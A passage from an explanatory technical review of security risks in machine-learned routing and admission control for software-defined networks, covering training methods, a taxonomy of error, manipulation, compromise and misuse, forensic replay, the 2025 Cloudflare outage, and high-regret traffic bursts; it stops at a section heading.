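# Security risks of machine-learned routing and admission control in software-defined networks

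## How a learned controller chooses routes and admits requests

In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller, which is separate from the switches, installs the rules they use to forward traffic. The controller computes routes using a view of the whole network, whereas each router in a traditional network computes its own routes from messages it exchanges with its neighbours. The part of a network that decides where traffic goes is called the control plane, and the part that carries the traffic is called the data plane. A learned controller uses a trained model to choose routes or to decide whether to accept requests for capacity. It can go wrong through ordinary error, manipulated inputs, corrupted training, takeover by an intruder or misuse by its operators. Because the controller sets the rules for every switch, a single bad decision can affect traffic far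 from where the problem began.

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates the modern form of the idea to 2007, when Stanford's Ethane project separated control logic from switch hardware in enterprise networks. Ethane led to OpenFlow, a standard interface through which a controller programs switches. Google later showed with B4, a private wide-area network joining distant data centres, that a central controller could do traffic engineering, which means dividing traffic among paths so that no link overloads.

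### The control loop

Most operators of large wide-area networks run the same basic cycle, which *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Every five minutes or so, the controller collects data from the switches on how much traffic flows between each pair of entry and exit points. It predicts these amounts for the next interval and runs an algorithm on the prediction. It then installs flow rules, which tell a switch what to do with packets that match a pattern. The rules divide each pair's traffic among a small set of paths chosen beforehand, usually 4 to 16.

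The controller infers the state of the network from simple measurements, called telemetry. *DRSIR* (Casas-Velasco, Caicedo Rendon and da Fonseca, 2021) describes how a learned router on an emulated network obtains them. Each switch counts the bytes that pass through its ports. The controller requests the count twice and divides the difference by the time between requests to get the load on the link, then subtracts that load from the link's capacity to get the free bandwidth. Loss is the difference between what one end of a link sent and what the other end received. To measure delay, the controller sends a probe out through one switch, across the link and back through the next switch, then subtracts its estimate of the time the probe spent travelling between controller and switches. All these figures depend on switches counting, reporting or forwarding correctly.

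The policy, the trained mapping from the controller's observations to its actions, uses these figures to choose a path or a division of traffic for each pair of nodes. In DRSIR, a separate module writes the chosen paths into the switches before the traffic arrives. Some controllers instead install a rule only when a switch receives a packet that matches no existing rule and requests one. The next round of telemetry records the effect of these decisions, so the controller produces part of its own input. If it clears a congested link, the next report shows that link nearly idle, and a crude policy may send all the traffic straight back.

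The controller takes time to respond to a change. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and two American universities, divides this delay into the time for news of the change to reach the controller, the time to compute new routes and the time to program them into the network. Computation can take the longest. On the large cloud networks in the study, an exact solution took about 350 seconds, during which traffic drifted about 20% from the figures the solver was using.

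### Scoring a routing decision

The main input to all this is the traffic matrix, a table of how much traffic goes from each entry point of the network to each exit. Write $D_{s,t}$ for the traffic from $s$ to $t$, and $x_p$ for the fraction of it that the controller sends along path $p$. The fractions for each pair add up to 1. The load on a link $e$ is the sum of everything whose path crosses it, and the usual score for a set of routes is the maximum link utilisation (MLU), load divided by capacity on the busiest link:

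$$f_e = \sum_{s,t}\;\sum_{p \in P_{st},\; e \in p} D_{s,t}\,x_p \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MLU} = \max_e \frac{f_e}{c_e}$$

Here $P_{st}$ is the set of paths from $s$ to $t$, and $c_e$ is the capacity of link $e$. Switch queues can absorb a short burst, but when the MLU stays above 1 the network loses traffic. Operators also care about values well below 1, since a low MLU leaves room for failures and sudden spikes.

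Suppose a small network has one entry point, one exit, and two separate 10 Gbit/s paths between them, and must carry 12 Gbit/s of traffic. If a share $x$ takes the first path, the MLU is the larger of $1.2x$ and $1.2(1-x)$. An even split puts 6 Gbit/s on each path and gives the lowest possible MLU, 0.6. An 80/20 split gives 0.96, so no traffic is lost but one path is almost full. Sending everything down the first path gives 1.2, which exceeds that path's capacity by 2 Gbit/s while the second path is unused.

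The best split also depends on network conditions, which change. If damage cuts the second path's capacity to 5 Gbit/s, the previously ideal even split gives an MLU of 1.2 on that path. The controller should send 8 Gbit/s over the first path and 4 Gbit/s over the second, for an MLU of 0.8, but it cannot do so until it receives information about the damage.

### Two ways to train a router

The more direct of the two methods exploits the fact that the MLU is a formula. If the controller has a record of past traffic, it can calculate exactly how well any set of routes would have done, with no need to try them. Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*, built a router called DOTE on this observation. Its neural network takes the twelve most recent traffic matrices and outputs the split for every pair of nodes. During training, the program takes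 twelve matrices from the record, lets the network choose splits, and computes the MLU those splits would have produced on the thirteenth. It then nudges the network's weights $\theta$ in whatever direction would have made that MLU lower:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{MLU}\big(\pi_\theta(D_{t-1},\dots,D_{t-12}),\,D_t\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\alpha$ the size of the step. (In practice the program averages over a batch of examples.) On the two-path network, with the share $x$ itself as the only adjustable number and a start at 0.8, the slope of the MLU is 1.2. A step size of 0.1 moves the share to 0.68 and then to 0.56, after which smaller steps settle it near one half.

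Predicting traffic and handing the prediction to a solver, as operators do now, can produce poor routes even when the prediction is good. Perry and colleagues give an example in which two sources each have a direct link to a destination and a detour over a shared link, all of capacity 1. Half the time the first source sends 5/3 and the second 5/6, and half the time the reverse. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 5/4 for each, which never occurs. The best splits for that prediction overload a direct link in either case, whereas sending 60% of each source's traffic down its direct link overloads nothing. DOTE's training finds the 60% split because it penalises bad routes rather than forecast errors.

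On recorded traffic from three production networks (the research networks Abilene and GÉANT, and Microsoft's private one), DOTE performed nearly as well as a hypothetical router that knew the next traffic matrix in advance. DOTE also provably converges to the optimum, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any mapping. The proof further assumes that any given sequence of traffic matrices is as likely in operation as it was in the training record, which matters more for security. A flash crowd or an attacker can break that assumption, and Ghavidel and colleagues note that learned routers perform poorly in the worst case.

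The other method, reinforcement learning, needs no formula for the outcome. The controller observes a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, which training maximizes over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the immediate reward matters, and near 1 a reward several steps away counts almost in full. According to *Asynchronous MultiAgent Reinforcement Learning for 5G Routing under Side Constraints* (2026), the approach began with learning inside individual routers, and SDN controllers later adopted it, using deep neural networks.

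DRSIR is a clear instance, though it reverses the usual sign. The state is a pair of nodes that need a route. The action is a choice among the 20 shortest paths between them. The "reward" is really a cost, which the router learns to make small:

$$R = \beta_1\,\frac{1}{\text{free bandwidth}} + \beta_2\,\text{delay} + \beta_3\,\text{loss}$$

with each measurement rescaled to a common range and all three weights set to 1 in the experiments. A neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and training pulls each estimate towards the cost just observed plus the discounted cost of the best next step:

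$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Early in training, the router picks many paths at random to learn their costs. Casas-Velasco and colleagues report that DRSIR had lower delay and loss than variants of the standard shortest-path method on emulated networks of 23 and 48 nodes, with links of at most 100 Mbit/s. They chose a discount factor of 0.1 and found that 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference. This is probably because DRSIR applies a method for sequential decisions to choices that barely affect one another. The next state is just another pair of nodes, and choosing a path for one pair hardly changes the measured costs that the router learns from for the next.

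Perry and colleagues similarly criticize reinforcement learning for needing more data, handling noise poorly and requiring laborious tuning. They call it an "overkill" for a problem where one can compute the consequences of an action directly. Trial and error on a live network also means deliberately sending customers' traffic down bad paths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training on logged data instead, together with a "shadow mode" in which the policy makes decisions that are not installed. Simulators are another alternative, but a policy can come to rely on simulated queue or channel behavior that would never occur in the real network.

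### Deciding which requests to accept

Admission control is the decision to accept, refuse or delay a request for network capacity. The order of requests matters because capacity the controller gives to one request is unavailable to later requests, which may be more valuable.

The two-path network carries 12 of its 20 Gbit/s, so 8 are free. A customer requests 4 Gbit/s, which would earn the operator 4 units. With probability $q$, another customer will soon request 6 Gbit/s, worth 12 units. The network can hold either request but not both, since $12+4+6=22$ exceeds 20. If the controller accepts the first request, it earns 4 units and must refuse the second, whereas if it refuses the first, it earns $12q$ on average. It should therefore accept the first request only when $q$ is below one third.

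A reinforcement learner handles the general case by estimating $V(c)$, the value of having $c$ units of capacity free with the future still to come. It accepts a request of size $b$ and immediate reward $r$ when

$$r + \gamma V(c-b) \;\ge\; \gamma V(c)$$

that is, when the reward at least covers the discounted value of the capacity it uses up. In the example this becomes $4 \ge 12\gamma q$. With an even chance of the larger request, a controller trained with $\gamma = 0.5$ accepts the small one, and a controller trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ refuses it. The discount factor that hardly mattered in DRSIR decides the outcome here.

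Real requests have durations, priorities and penalties for failing to deliver the promised service. They may be for a network slice, a share of a mobile network's resources reserved for one service or customer, which can include both computing and transport capacity. An accepted request is also harder to undo than a route, because the controller can correct a poor traffic split at the next cycle, but a customer with a contract for 4 Gbit/s keeps that capacity. Refusals also leave the controller's data incomplete, since there is no record of how much of the requested capacity a refused customer would have used.

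Data-centre operators already use something similar to admission control for bulk transfers between sites. Perry and colleagues describe agents in the sending machines' operating systems that report each application's demand to a broker, which passes the totals to a central optimiser and enforces the rates the optimiser allocates. A variant of DOTE caps the traffic on each path, scaling the caps so that no link can exceed its capacity. Both methods limit how much traffic enters the network, but neither weighs a current request against an unknown later one.

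### What learned control offers, and how much of it is in use

A trained model is attractive mostly because it is fast. The slow computation happens during training, and the model then answers in a single forward pass. Bothra and colleagues cite growth of four to seven times in large cloud networks over five years, and average demand swings of 35% within five minutes. They also counted hundreds of changes in link capacity every day in one large cloud network. Among conventional solvers, one quick method finishes in about 2 seconds but reaches only 92% of the optimum, while the exact calculation takes 350 seconds. Bothra and colleagues estimate that at this scale, a few percentage points of efficiency can be worth more than 100 million dollars a year.

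The size of the speedup depends on the comparison. On GÉANT, DOTE took 2 milliseconds and a standard solver took 40. On Microsoft's full network, DOTE took 0.2 seconds and the solver took 1 second, a fivefold gain on a calculation that was already fast. Those timings are for minimising the MLU. The calculation that takes minutes has a different goal, max-min fairness, which raises the smallest customer's allocation as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Many operators use that goal, and Bothra and colleagues set learned solvers aside because those solvers do not support it. So the best-known learned routers speed up a calculation that operators could often finish in time anyway.

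Research is moving towards harder problems. *NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles routing that prepares for many possible link failures at once under strict capacity limits, and reports speed-ups of 100 to 100,000 times over a solver on production-style networks.

Learned controllers are also attractive because they can adapt to traffic. Perry and colleagues found that customer-facing demand on Microsoft's network could exceed a hundred times its average for long periods. No forecaster predicts such traffic well, but a model trained directly on outcomes can still find ways to split traffic across paths that work for most of it. *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering* (Alam, Kolar and Thottan, 2024) likewise cites scale and changeability as the reasons to use machine learning.

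Central control is well established in production. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google merged its two wide-area networks into one software-defined network, and Microsoft has done much the same with a network called OneWAN, according to the engineering conference @Scale. Trained policies for choosing routes are less established. Ghavidel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that most deployed systems still use hand-designed heuristics, and that some use approximations with a guaranteed bound on the error. *Learning to Flow (Between Datacenters)*, an April 2026 article on the same direct training method as DOTE, still describes current practice as predicting demand and then optimising for it.

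*Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls existing learned schemes impractical, for two reasons. The first is that network layouts keep changing, with tens of distinct layouts in a few weeks on one operator's network, while a model like DOTE has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. DOTE can shift traffic off a failed path, but adding a node makes it unusable until it is retrained. The second is that models that do cope with changing layouts need a lot of memory. HARP, one of the best, took more than 80 GiB to train on a network of 754 nodes. Geminet brings that below 10 GiB, so this obstacle may not last. Plain neural networks also cannot enforce capacity limits and so drop traffic needlessly, as *Teal* (2022) notes, and *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still lists this problem among the obstacles to practical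 use.

Reinforcement learning looks no closer to routine use. FABRIC's *Teaching Networks to Think* (April 2026) described learned traffic engineering as under development on a research testbed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) says dependable large-scale control is still "challenging" in mobile radio networks, which face different constraints.

Operators aim to go further than this. In Fierce Network's *Google wants to make its 2M-mile fiber network fully autonomous* (2025), a Google vice-president said that AI agents would run the company's network "with no manual intervention" by the end of that year. This target covered capacity planning and fault handling as well as routing. Zhang and colleagues find that analytics and telemetry output often remains advisory, and that language models mostly draft changes for other software to check and execute.

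None of these accounts describes an operator that lets a trained policy install routes on a production backbone unaided. Such operators may exist, since companies publish selectively, and equipment vendors or telephone companies may ship learned components that never appear in a research paper. But so far, researchers have measured damage to learned routing only with replayed traffic, simulators and testbeds, and real operators probably surround a model with safeguards that these experiments leave out.

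### Where the loop can fail

Suppose the controller of the two-path network should send 6 Gbit/s down each path but instead sends 11 Gbit/s down one and 1 Gbit/s down the other. The busier path is now at 1.1 times its capacity and loses traffic. Several different faults could cause this split.

Wrong inputs can lead a good policy to split traffic badly, for example when a switch under-reports the load on the first path or reports the second as broken. The policy itself may also be bad because the record of past traffic used in training came from months when the second path was unreliable, or because somebody altered the record. In some designs, false telemetry corrupts training as well. DRSIR's state contains only the names of two nodes, so its measurements affect the router only through the reward, and a false packet-loss figure makes the router learn from a wrong reward.

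Even when nobody has tampered with the inputs or training data, the model can compute a poor split for a traffic matrix unlike any it was trained on. An intruder who controls the software around the model doesn't need to deceive the model, and can change its output from 6 and 6 to 11 and 1. Installation can also go wrong, because a sound set of rules may reach only some switches or arrive minutes late, after the traffic has changed.

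These faults can all overload a link, so an operator who watches only the maximum link utilization (MLU) cannot tell them apart. They need largely different repairs. Retraining may help a router that learned a poor policy from accurate telemetry, but it does not fix a switch that misreports its load.

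## Error, manipulation, compromise and misuse

The 11-and-1 split on the two-path network overloads the same link whatever its cause. To sort the possible causes into four cases, an investigator has to ask who acted, what authority that person had over the controller, and which part of the loop went wrong.

In error, nobody intends harm. A switch miscounts, an engineer trains the model on unrepresentative months, or a bug drops half the rules before they reach the switches. In manipulation, an outsider feeds bad inputs to a correctly working controller, which then makes a bad decision. In compromise, an attacker changes the model or its software, or uses a stolen password to give the controller orders. In misuse, somebody authorized to run the controller uses it for an illegitimate purpose, and the model, software and telemetry may all be working correctly.

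The amount of damage does not reliably show whether the cause was error, manipulation, compromise or misuse. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a literature review, notes that a single faulty or malicious application can crash the controller it runs on or take control of every switch.

Poisoning, which means corrupting the data or rewards a model learns from, could be classed as manipulation or compromise, but compromise is the better label. Although the attacker may have only an outsider's access, the damage stays in the model after the false data stop, so the owner has to repair the model as well as the inputs.

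### Who can reach which part of the loop

In the 1960s, people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes", which imitated the tones telephone exchanges used as commands. This worked because the commands travelled on the same line as the voice, and phone companies ended it by moving them to a separate channel. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are undoing this separation. A conventional router doesn't choose its routes based on the traffic it forwards, so an attacker must first get into the control plane to change them. But if the network reacts to load, delay or loss, anyone who can send packets has some influence over its decisions.

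Their threat model has three attackers, all of whom know the system's code and settings but not its secret keys. A host attacker controls one or more infected machines and can alter what they send and receive or inject new traffic from them. An interceptor sits on one or more links and can record, change, delay, drop or inject traffic there, but cannot break encryption. An operator-level attacker can do all of this anywhere in the network and also change its configuration.

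Meier and colleagues also distinguish a system's algorithm from its state, the stored measurements on which the algorithm acts. Hosts and interceptors can corrupt the state, but changing the algorithm requires operator privileges. This distinction is weaker for a trained controller because its algorithm is partly learned from past traffic. A host that influences the training data can therefore alter the algorithm without operator privileges.

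The operator level also covers both compromise and misuse. Meier and colleagues mention that an attacker might reach it by phishing an honest operator, which is compromise. An employee who enters the same commands with their own password commits misuse. Both have the same powers, but only the employee is authorized to hold them.

None of the systems in the paper was a learned SDN controller. The worked attacks concern a video-streaming optimiser, a congestion-control protocol and Blink, which reroutes traffic inside switches when it infers a failure. The three levels also describe access to a learned SDN controller well, but the measured effects apply less directly.

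*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a more general scheme that divides attacks on predictive models mainly by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker modifies the inputs to a deployed model. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker may corrupt the data or change the model's parameters directly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It usually requires access at both stages, since the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later supply it as an input, but control of the source code can also be enough to plant one. The scheme also covers privacy attacks, in which someone with permission to query a model extracts information about it or its training data.

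Evasion is thus a form of manipulation, and poisoning is a form of compromise. The other causes mostly fall outside the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, who exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary and leave attacks on the platform a model runs on to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their category "misuse violations" concerns people getting around the safeguards of generative models, so it doesn't cover an operator who abuses a router.

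| Case | Who acts | What goes wrong | Access needed | Machine-learning category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Anyone, with no harmful intent | Any part of the loop | None beyond normal work | Out of scope |
| Manipulation | Outsider with no authority over the controller | Inputs to a working model | Host or interceptor | Evasion |
| Compromise | Intruder, malicious supplier or source of false training data | Model, training or surrounding software | Usually operator; sometimes only host or interceptor for poisoning | Poisoning and backdoors; platform attacks out of scope |
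| Misuse | Authorised person or the operating company | The purpose of the controller's orders | Operator | None |

### Cases near the boundaries

Suppose a customer of the two-path network needs 4 Gbit/s but asks for 8, to be safe. The controller grants the request, which uses up all the free capacity, and then has to refuse the next customer while 4 Gbit/s sits idle. This is manipulation motivated by self-interest. The customer meant no harm, but it had no authority over the controller and knowingly gave a false figure to get a better decision. The same request would be ordinary error if the customer had misjudged its needs. If the contract sells reservations and the customer pays for all 8 Gbit/s, the request contains no false statement, and the operator has sold the capacity.

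The same kind of inflated figure has also occurred by accident in a real network. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks an SDN controller's inputs. They ran it alongside a large cloud provider's wide-area network for four weeks. During that time, a new software release counted demand twice, and one copy of the demand database held doubled figures for most of three days before staff noticed. The error affected some capacity-planning systems but not routing, because the live controller used another copy.

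A sudden crowd is harder to classify because its requests may all be genuine. In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to send comments to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and its comment system became unavailable. The next day the agency said it had suffered distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target at once. The Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks* says the FCC's Inspector General later concluded that no such attack had occurred and that a "flash crowd" was likely part of the cause. The investigators had looked for identical requests, identical browser labels and large simultaneous waves. They found no evidence of coordination, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, and the FBI knew of none.

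A learned controller faces the same difficulty as that website, because its counters are accurate whether the traffic comes from a crowd of users or a flood attack. The "bad inputs" in the definition of manipulation must therefore include genuine traffic that somebody sends to provoke a bad decision. If a controller responds badly to people who only want to use a service, that is ordinary error, even if a television host told them all to visit at once.

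When an operator slows a rival's traffic, it may be unclear whether this counts as misuse even if the facts are known. CNN, reporting on the FCC affair, pointed out that without net neutrality rules a provider can make one video service load more slowly than another. Whether a flow rule is misuse or a commercial decision may therefore depend on whether the country forbids it. Asking whether the employee had permission doesn't help, since the company may have given the order. The standard has to come from outside the controller, in law or in contracts with customers.

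One act can also belong to two cases. Meier and colleagues consider Pytheas, a system that chooses video-streaming settings for groups of similar users based on the quality those users report. A network operator that throttles traffic to one content site could drive entire groups to another site and overload it. The operator would be misusing its own network and manipulating someone else's controller.

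Finally, a policy can do harm by pursuing exactly the reward its designers gave it. Suppose a link can carry 10 Gbit/s, and a large flow offers 10 Gbit/s while a small one offers 0.1. If the reward is total traffic delivered, the policy scores 10 whether it carries all of the small flow and 9.9 Gbit/s of the large one, or carries all of the large flow and drops the small one. Trimming one customer's traffic by 1% therefore earns the same reward as cutting another customer off, and any slight advantage to handling fewer flows would tip the policy towards dropping the small flow. Max-min fairness would give the small flow its full 0.1 Gbit/s.

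If the designers did not foresee this, it is an ordinary error. If they foresaw it and kept the reward because small customers rarely complain, it starts to look like misuse, at least where those customers' contracts promise them service. The trained weights could be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to look at design notes and complaints to tell them apart.

### Telling the causes apart

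Krentsel and colleagues read the post-mortems of every major outage at a large cloud network between 2019 and 2024. The most common root cause was incorrect inputs to the SDN controller, which started more than a third of the outages. In one outage, an update caused the programs that map the network to stop waiting for every router to reply. The controller received a map missing about a third of the real capacity, computed the best possible routes for that map, and throttled traffic that the network had room to carry. An attacker who suppressed the same replies would have produced the same map and the same congestion. The controller used a conventional solver, but a trained policy needs the same kinds of input and would receive the same bad map.

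Investigators usually start from some sense of how common attacks are. For the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, counted 188 major incidents in a year. System failures caused 60% of them, human errors 19%, natural phenomena 13% and malicious actions 8%. By Bayes' rule, a symptom changes the odds of an attack only as far as attacks produce it more often than other causes do:

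$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{symptom})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{symptom})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{symptom}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{symptom}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

If the prior probability of an attack is 8%, observing congestion that is equally likely with or without an attack leaves it at 8%. A symptom three times as likely under attack raises the probability to only about 21%, and a symptom would have to be 11.5 times as likely under attack to make the odds even.

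The 8% is a rough starting point for learned routing. Among malicious causes, arson, cable cuts and cable theft accounted for the most hours of lost service, so the share due to digital manipulation was probably smaller. But the count covers significant incidents, nearly all of them outages, so it might miss an attacker who quietly diverted traffic through a chosen link.

An investigator can get better evidence by repeating the decision with an approved copy of the model, first on the recorded telemetry and then on inputs rebuilt from sources that a suspect could not have altered. Suppose the switches on the two-path network hold rules for an 11-and-1 split when the right answer was 6 and 6. If the approved model returns 6 and 6 on the recorded telemetry, the fault lies in an altered model, in the software around it or in installation. If it returns 11 and 1 on the recorded telemetry but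 6 and 6 on the trusted inputs, the telemetry was wrong. If it returns 11 and 1 on both, the approved policy is bad, whether from poor training, poisoning or a badly chosen reward. The operator must also have kept any random choices and stored state so that the replay can reproduce them.

Redundant measurements can provide trusted inputs. Traffic that leaves one end of a link should arrive at the other, and the demand reported for a pair of nodes should appear in the counters along its path. Krentsel and colleagues use the pattern of mismatches to locate a fault. A bad counter does not match its neighbours, whereas a false demand figure does not match the counters all along the route. A customer who announces 8 Gbit/s and sends 4 would produce the second pattern, but so would a bug in the customer's software.

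Replay identifies the faulty part of the loop, but establishing who was responsible requires other records. If switches sign their telemetry with a secret key, the controller can detect changes made in transit, which largely rules out an interceptor as the source of a false figure. The signature is still valid if the switch itself miscounts or an intruder controls it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the hash of the model in use differs from that of the approved model, somebody has changed the weights. A matching hash does not rule out poisoning, because the operator may have unknowingly trained and approved a poisoned model. To investigate poisoning, the operator also needs hashes of the training data and a record of where the data came from.

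Change logs record which account altered which setting and when. They are the best evidence for distinguishing a botched update from an intrusion, though an intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee. In an SDN, the controller is a convenient place to collect this history. *SecTracer* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder for company networks that stores packets, topology, policies, configurations and forwarding rules in time order, and reduces throughput by less than 1%. The paper's motivating example combines error with compromise. An administrator moves a manager's machine to another switch and forgets to update the security settings, and an intruder already in the network uses the gap to reach the machine. An investigation that stopped after finding the misconfiguration would miss the intruder.

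Lee and colleagues rely heavily on the assumption that attackers cannot tamper with the recorder. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an example, involving a program's execution rather than a network, in which an attacker has disguised malicious activity in the software telemetry. An automated diagnosis based on that telemetry attributes the activity to a misconfiguration or incomplete logging, of low or medium severity. *Self-Modeling Based Diagnosis of Software-Defined Networks* (2015) shows how much a few readings can change the diagnosis of an SDN fault. When a host's processor was busy, the diagnostic program identified that host as the root cause and gave the controller a 7.9% probability of being the cause. When the controller's processor was busy instead, that probability rose to 96.9%. An intruder able to fake the processor readings could probably steer the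 investigation in the same way.

There is less research on distinguishing faults from attacks than on detecting anomalies. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about power systems, where analysts still combine physical measurements with software records by hand. Its partly automated method traces how a suspect measurement travels through the program to a control command, then compares the logged events with known patterns. The method was tested on five case studies, including one that explores how it can reach the wrong answer. For mobile networks, *C-RE-ACT* (2026) automates the early triage of incidents, but it was tested only with injected delay and loss on one testbed, so it is unknown how it would treat ordinary congestion or a misconfiguration that resembles an attack.

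### An outage that looked like an attack

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites, stopped most of its core traffic for about three hours. The fault was in request filtering, not SDN routing, but the case is useful because a trained model was in the path of live traffic and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem, including its staff's wrong first guess about the cause.

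The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. It reads a file listing the traits, or features, to consider, and a database query regenerates this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of a security improvement. The query then returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the file's length. The filtering software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the longer file exceeded the limit, the software crashed and visitors received error pages.

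Staff had decent reasons to suspect an attack. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again, which Cloudflare calls "very unusual behavior for an internal error". This happened because engineers were updating the database cluster piece by piece, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, making it look as if somebody was attacking both. The Aisuru botnet had recently launched a series of very large floods, and staff wondered in their incident chat whether this was another one.

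ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw error responses that indicated a processing failure on the servers rather than a problem with network connectivity. That narrowed down the location but did not exclude an attacker. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and at 14:24 they tested an older version and saw the service recover. The test was effectively a replay, in which the same software ran on a trusted input without the fault. However, restoring an older file would also have worked if the bad file had been malicious. The recorded permission change, together with the way the query handled it, explained how the bad file could arise without an attacker. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything had recovered by 17:06.

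Some customers were still on an older version of the filtering software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors. For learned routing, this kind of failure is more worrying than a crash, because a controller that keeps running and installs bad routes gives its operators much less evidence of a fault.

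Under the definitions above, the outage was ordinary error, because authorised staff made a well-meant change that damaged an input. The software treated the file as trusted because it came from inside the company, and an intruder with access to the database could have exploited that. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input. Such a check can reject an oversized file before anyone knows whether a colleague or an attacker produced it.

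## Traffic that learned routing handles badly

Traffic that is genuine and accurately measured, but unlike anything in a learned router's training data, can overload links even when every part of the network works as designed and nobody has broken into it. A limit on file size would not protect the router from such traffic.

### Why a good average can hide a bad failure

Training lowers the average error over a record of past traffic, and rare events barely affect that average. Suppose a router's MLU is usually 1.05 times the best possible, but one traffic matrix in 10,000 pushes it to 6 times. That matrix raises the average ratio only from 1.05 to about 1.0505, so training does little to improve the routing for it. A matrix that never appears in the record has no effect on training, so the router's response to it depends entirely on weights fitted to other traffic.

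*FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on routing that withstands bursts, gives an example in which links of capacity 2 join three sites in a triangle. Each pair of sites normally exchanges 1 unit of traffic. Using only the direct links gives a maximum link utilization (MLU) of 0.5, the lowest possible, but if one pair's traffic jumps to 4, the MLU rises to 2. Splitting every pair's traffic evenly between the direct link and the detour through the third site lowers the MLU during the burst to 1.5, but raises it on an ordinary day to 0.75. A router trained only on ordinary days should therefore learn the direct routes, which are optimal for its training data but give no protection against a burst.

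A traffic burst does the same damage whether it comes from a product launch or a botnet, but an attacker can choose when it starts and how long it lasts. A pattern that arises by chance in one of every 100,000 five-minute intervals appears about once a year and may be over by the next interval. An attacker who knows the pattern can send it during the busiest hour and keep sending it. An operator can therefore use past traffic to estimate how often the pattern will arise by chance, but past traffic is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

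### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

The MLU can be high because the router chose poor routes or because no routes could carry the traffic. If the triangle network uses its direct routes and all three pairs jump to 4 units, the MLU is 2. No routing can lower it, because 12 units of traffic need at least 12 units of link capacity and the network has 6. If instead only the traffic between A and B jumps, to 2.6 units, the MLU is 1.3 and the direct link loses traffic. The router could have avoided this loss by sending 1.8 units directly and 0.8 through C, which would put every link at 0.9 utilization.

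Regret separates these two cases. It is the gap between what a controller achieves and the best achievable under the same conditions:

$$R(e) = J(\text{best policy};\,e) - J(\text{controller};\,e)$$

Here $e$ is the conditions, such as the traffic and the link capacities, and $J$ is a policy's score under them. If the score is minus the MLU, the regret is 0 for the large flood and 0.4 for the smaller burst. A search for the highest regret would therefore pick the burst, where better routing would have delivered all the traffic, whereas a search for the lowest score would pick the flood, from which the operator learns only that the network is too small.

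High-regret traffic also suits an attacker with limited means. The burst requires 1.6 extra units of traffic, compared with 9 for the flood, because the router's own mistake causes part of the damage.

### Six times worse than the optimum

Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, built a tool that searches for inputs that a learned model handles badly, before an operator deploys it. Earlier white-box tools need a faithful mathematical model of every component, which is hard to write for a whole system. Black-box tools avoid this requirement but search inefficiently, by repeatedly changing an input slightly and observing the result. The new "gray-box" tool can work without precise mathematical models of all the components. It ran faster than earlier tools and found substantially worse cases. On some inputs, a state-of-the-art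 learned traffic-engineering pipeline did 6 times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than the pipeline's own designers had found.

A router with six equal, separate paths would get a ratio of 6 if it sent everything down one of them. With two such paths, the ratio could never exceed 2. By contrast, DOTE's ratio stayed close to 1 on the recorded traffic that Perry and colleagues used to test it.

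Whether a ratio of 6 causes traffic loss depends on how busy the network is. If the best possible MLU is 0.1, a router six times worse reaches 0.6, so a 10 Gbit/s link carries 6 Gbit/s and drops nothing. If the best possible MLU is 0.5, the router reaches 3, so the same link receives 30 Gbit/s and has to drop at least 20. Loss begins when the best possible MLU exceeds one sixth, or about 0.17. Operators want better traffic engineering partly so that they can fill their links further, which can make the same flaw more serious.

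The tool is meant for operators, who have the model. An outsider would need a stolen copy or a surrogate model, which the attacker builds to imitate the victim's. The quality of a search on a surrogate would depend on how closely it matched the victim's model.

### A search for regret

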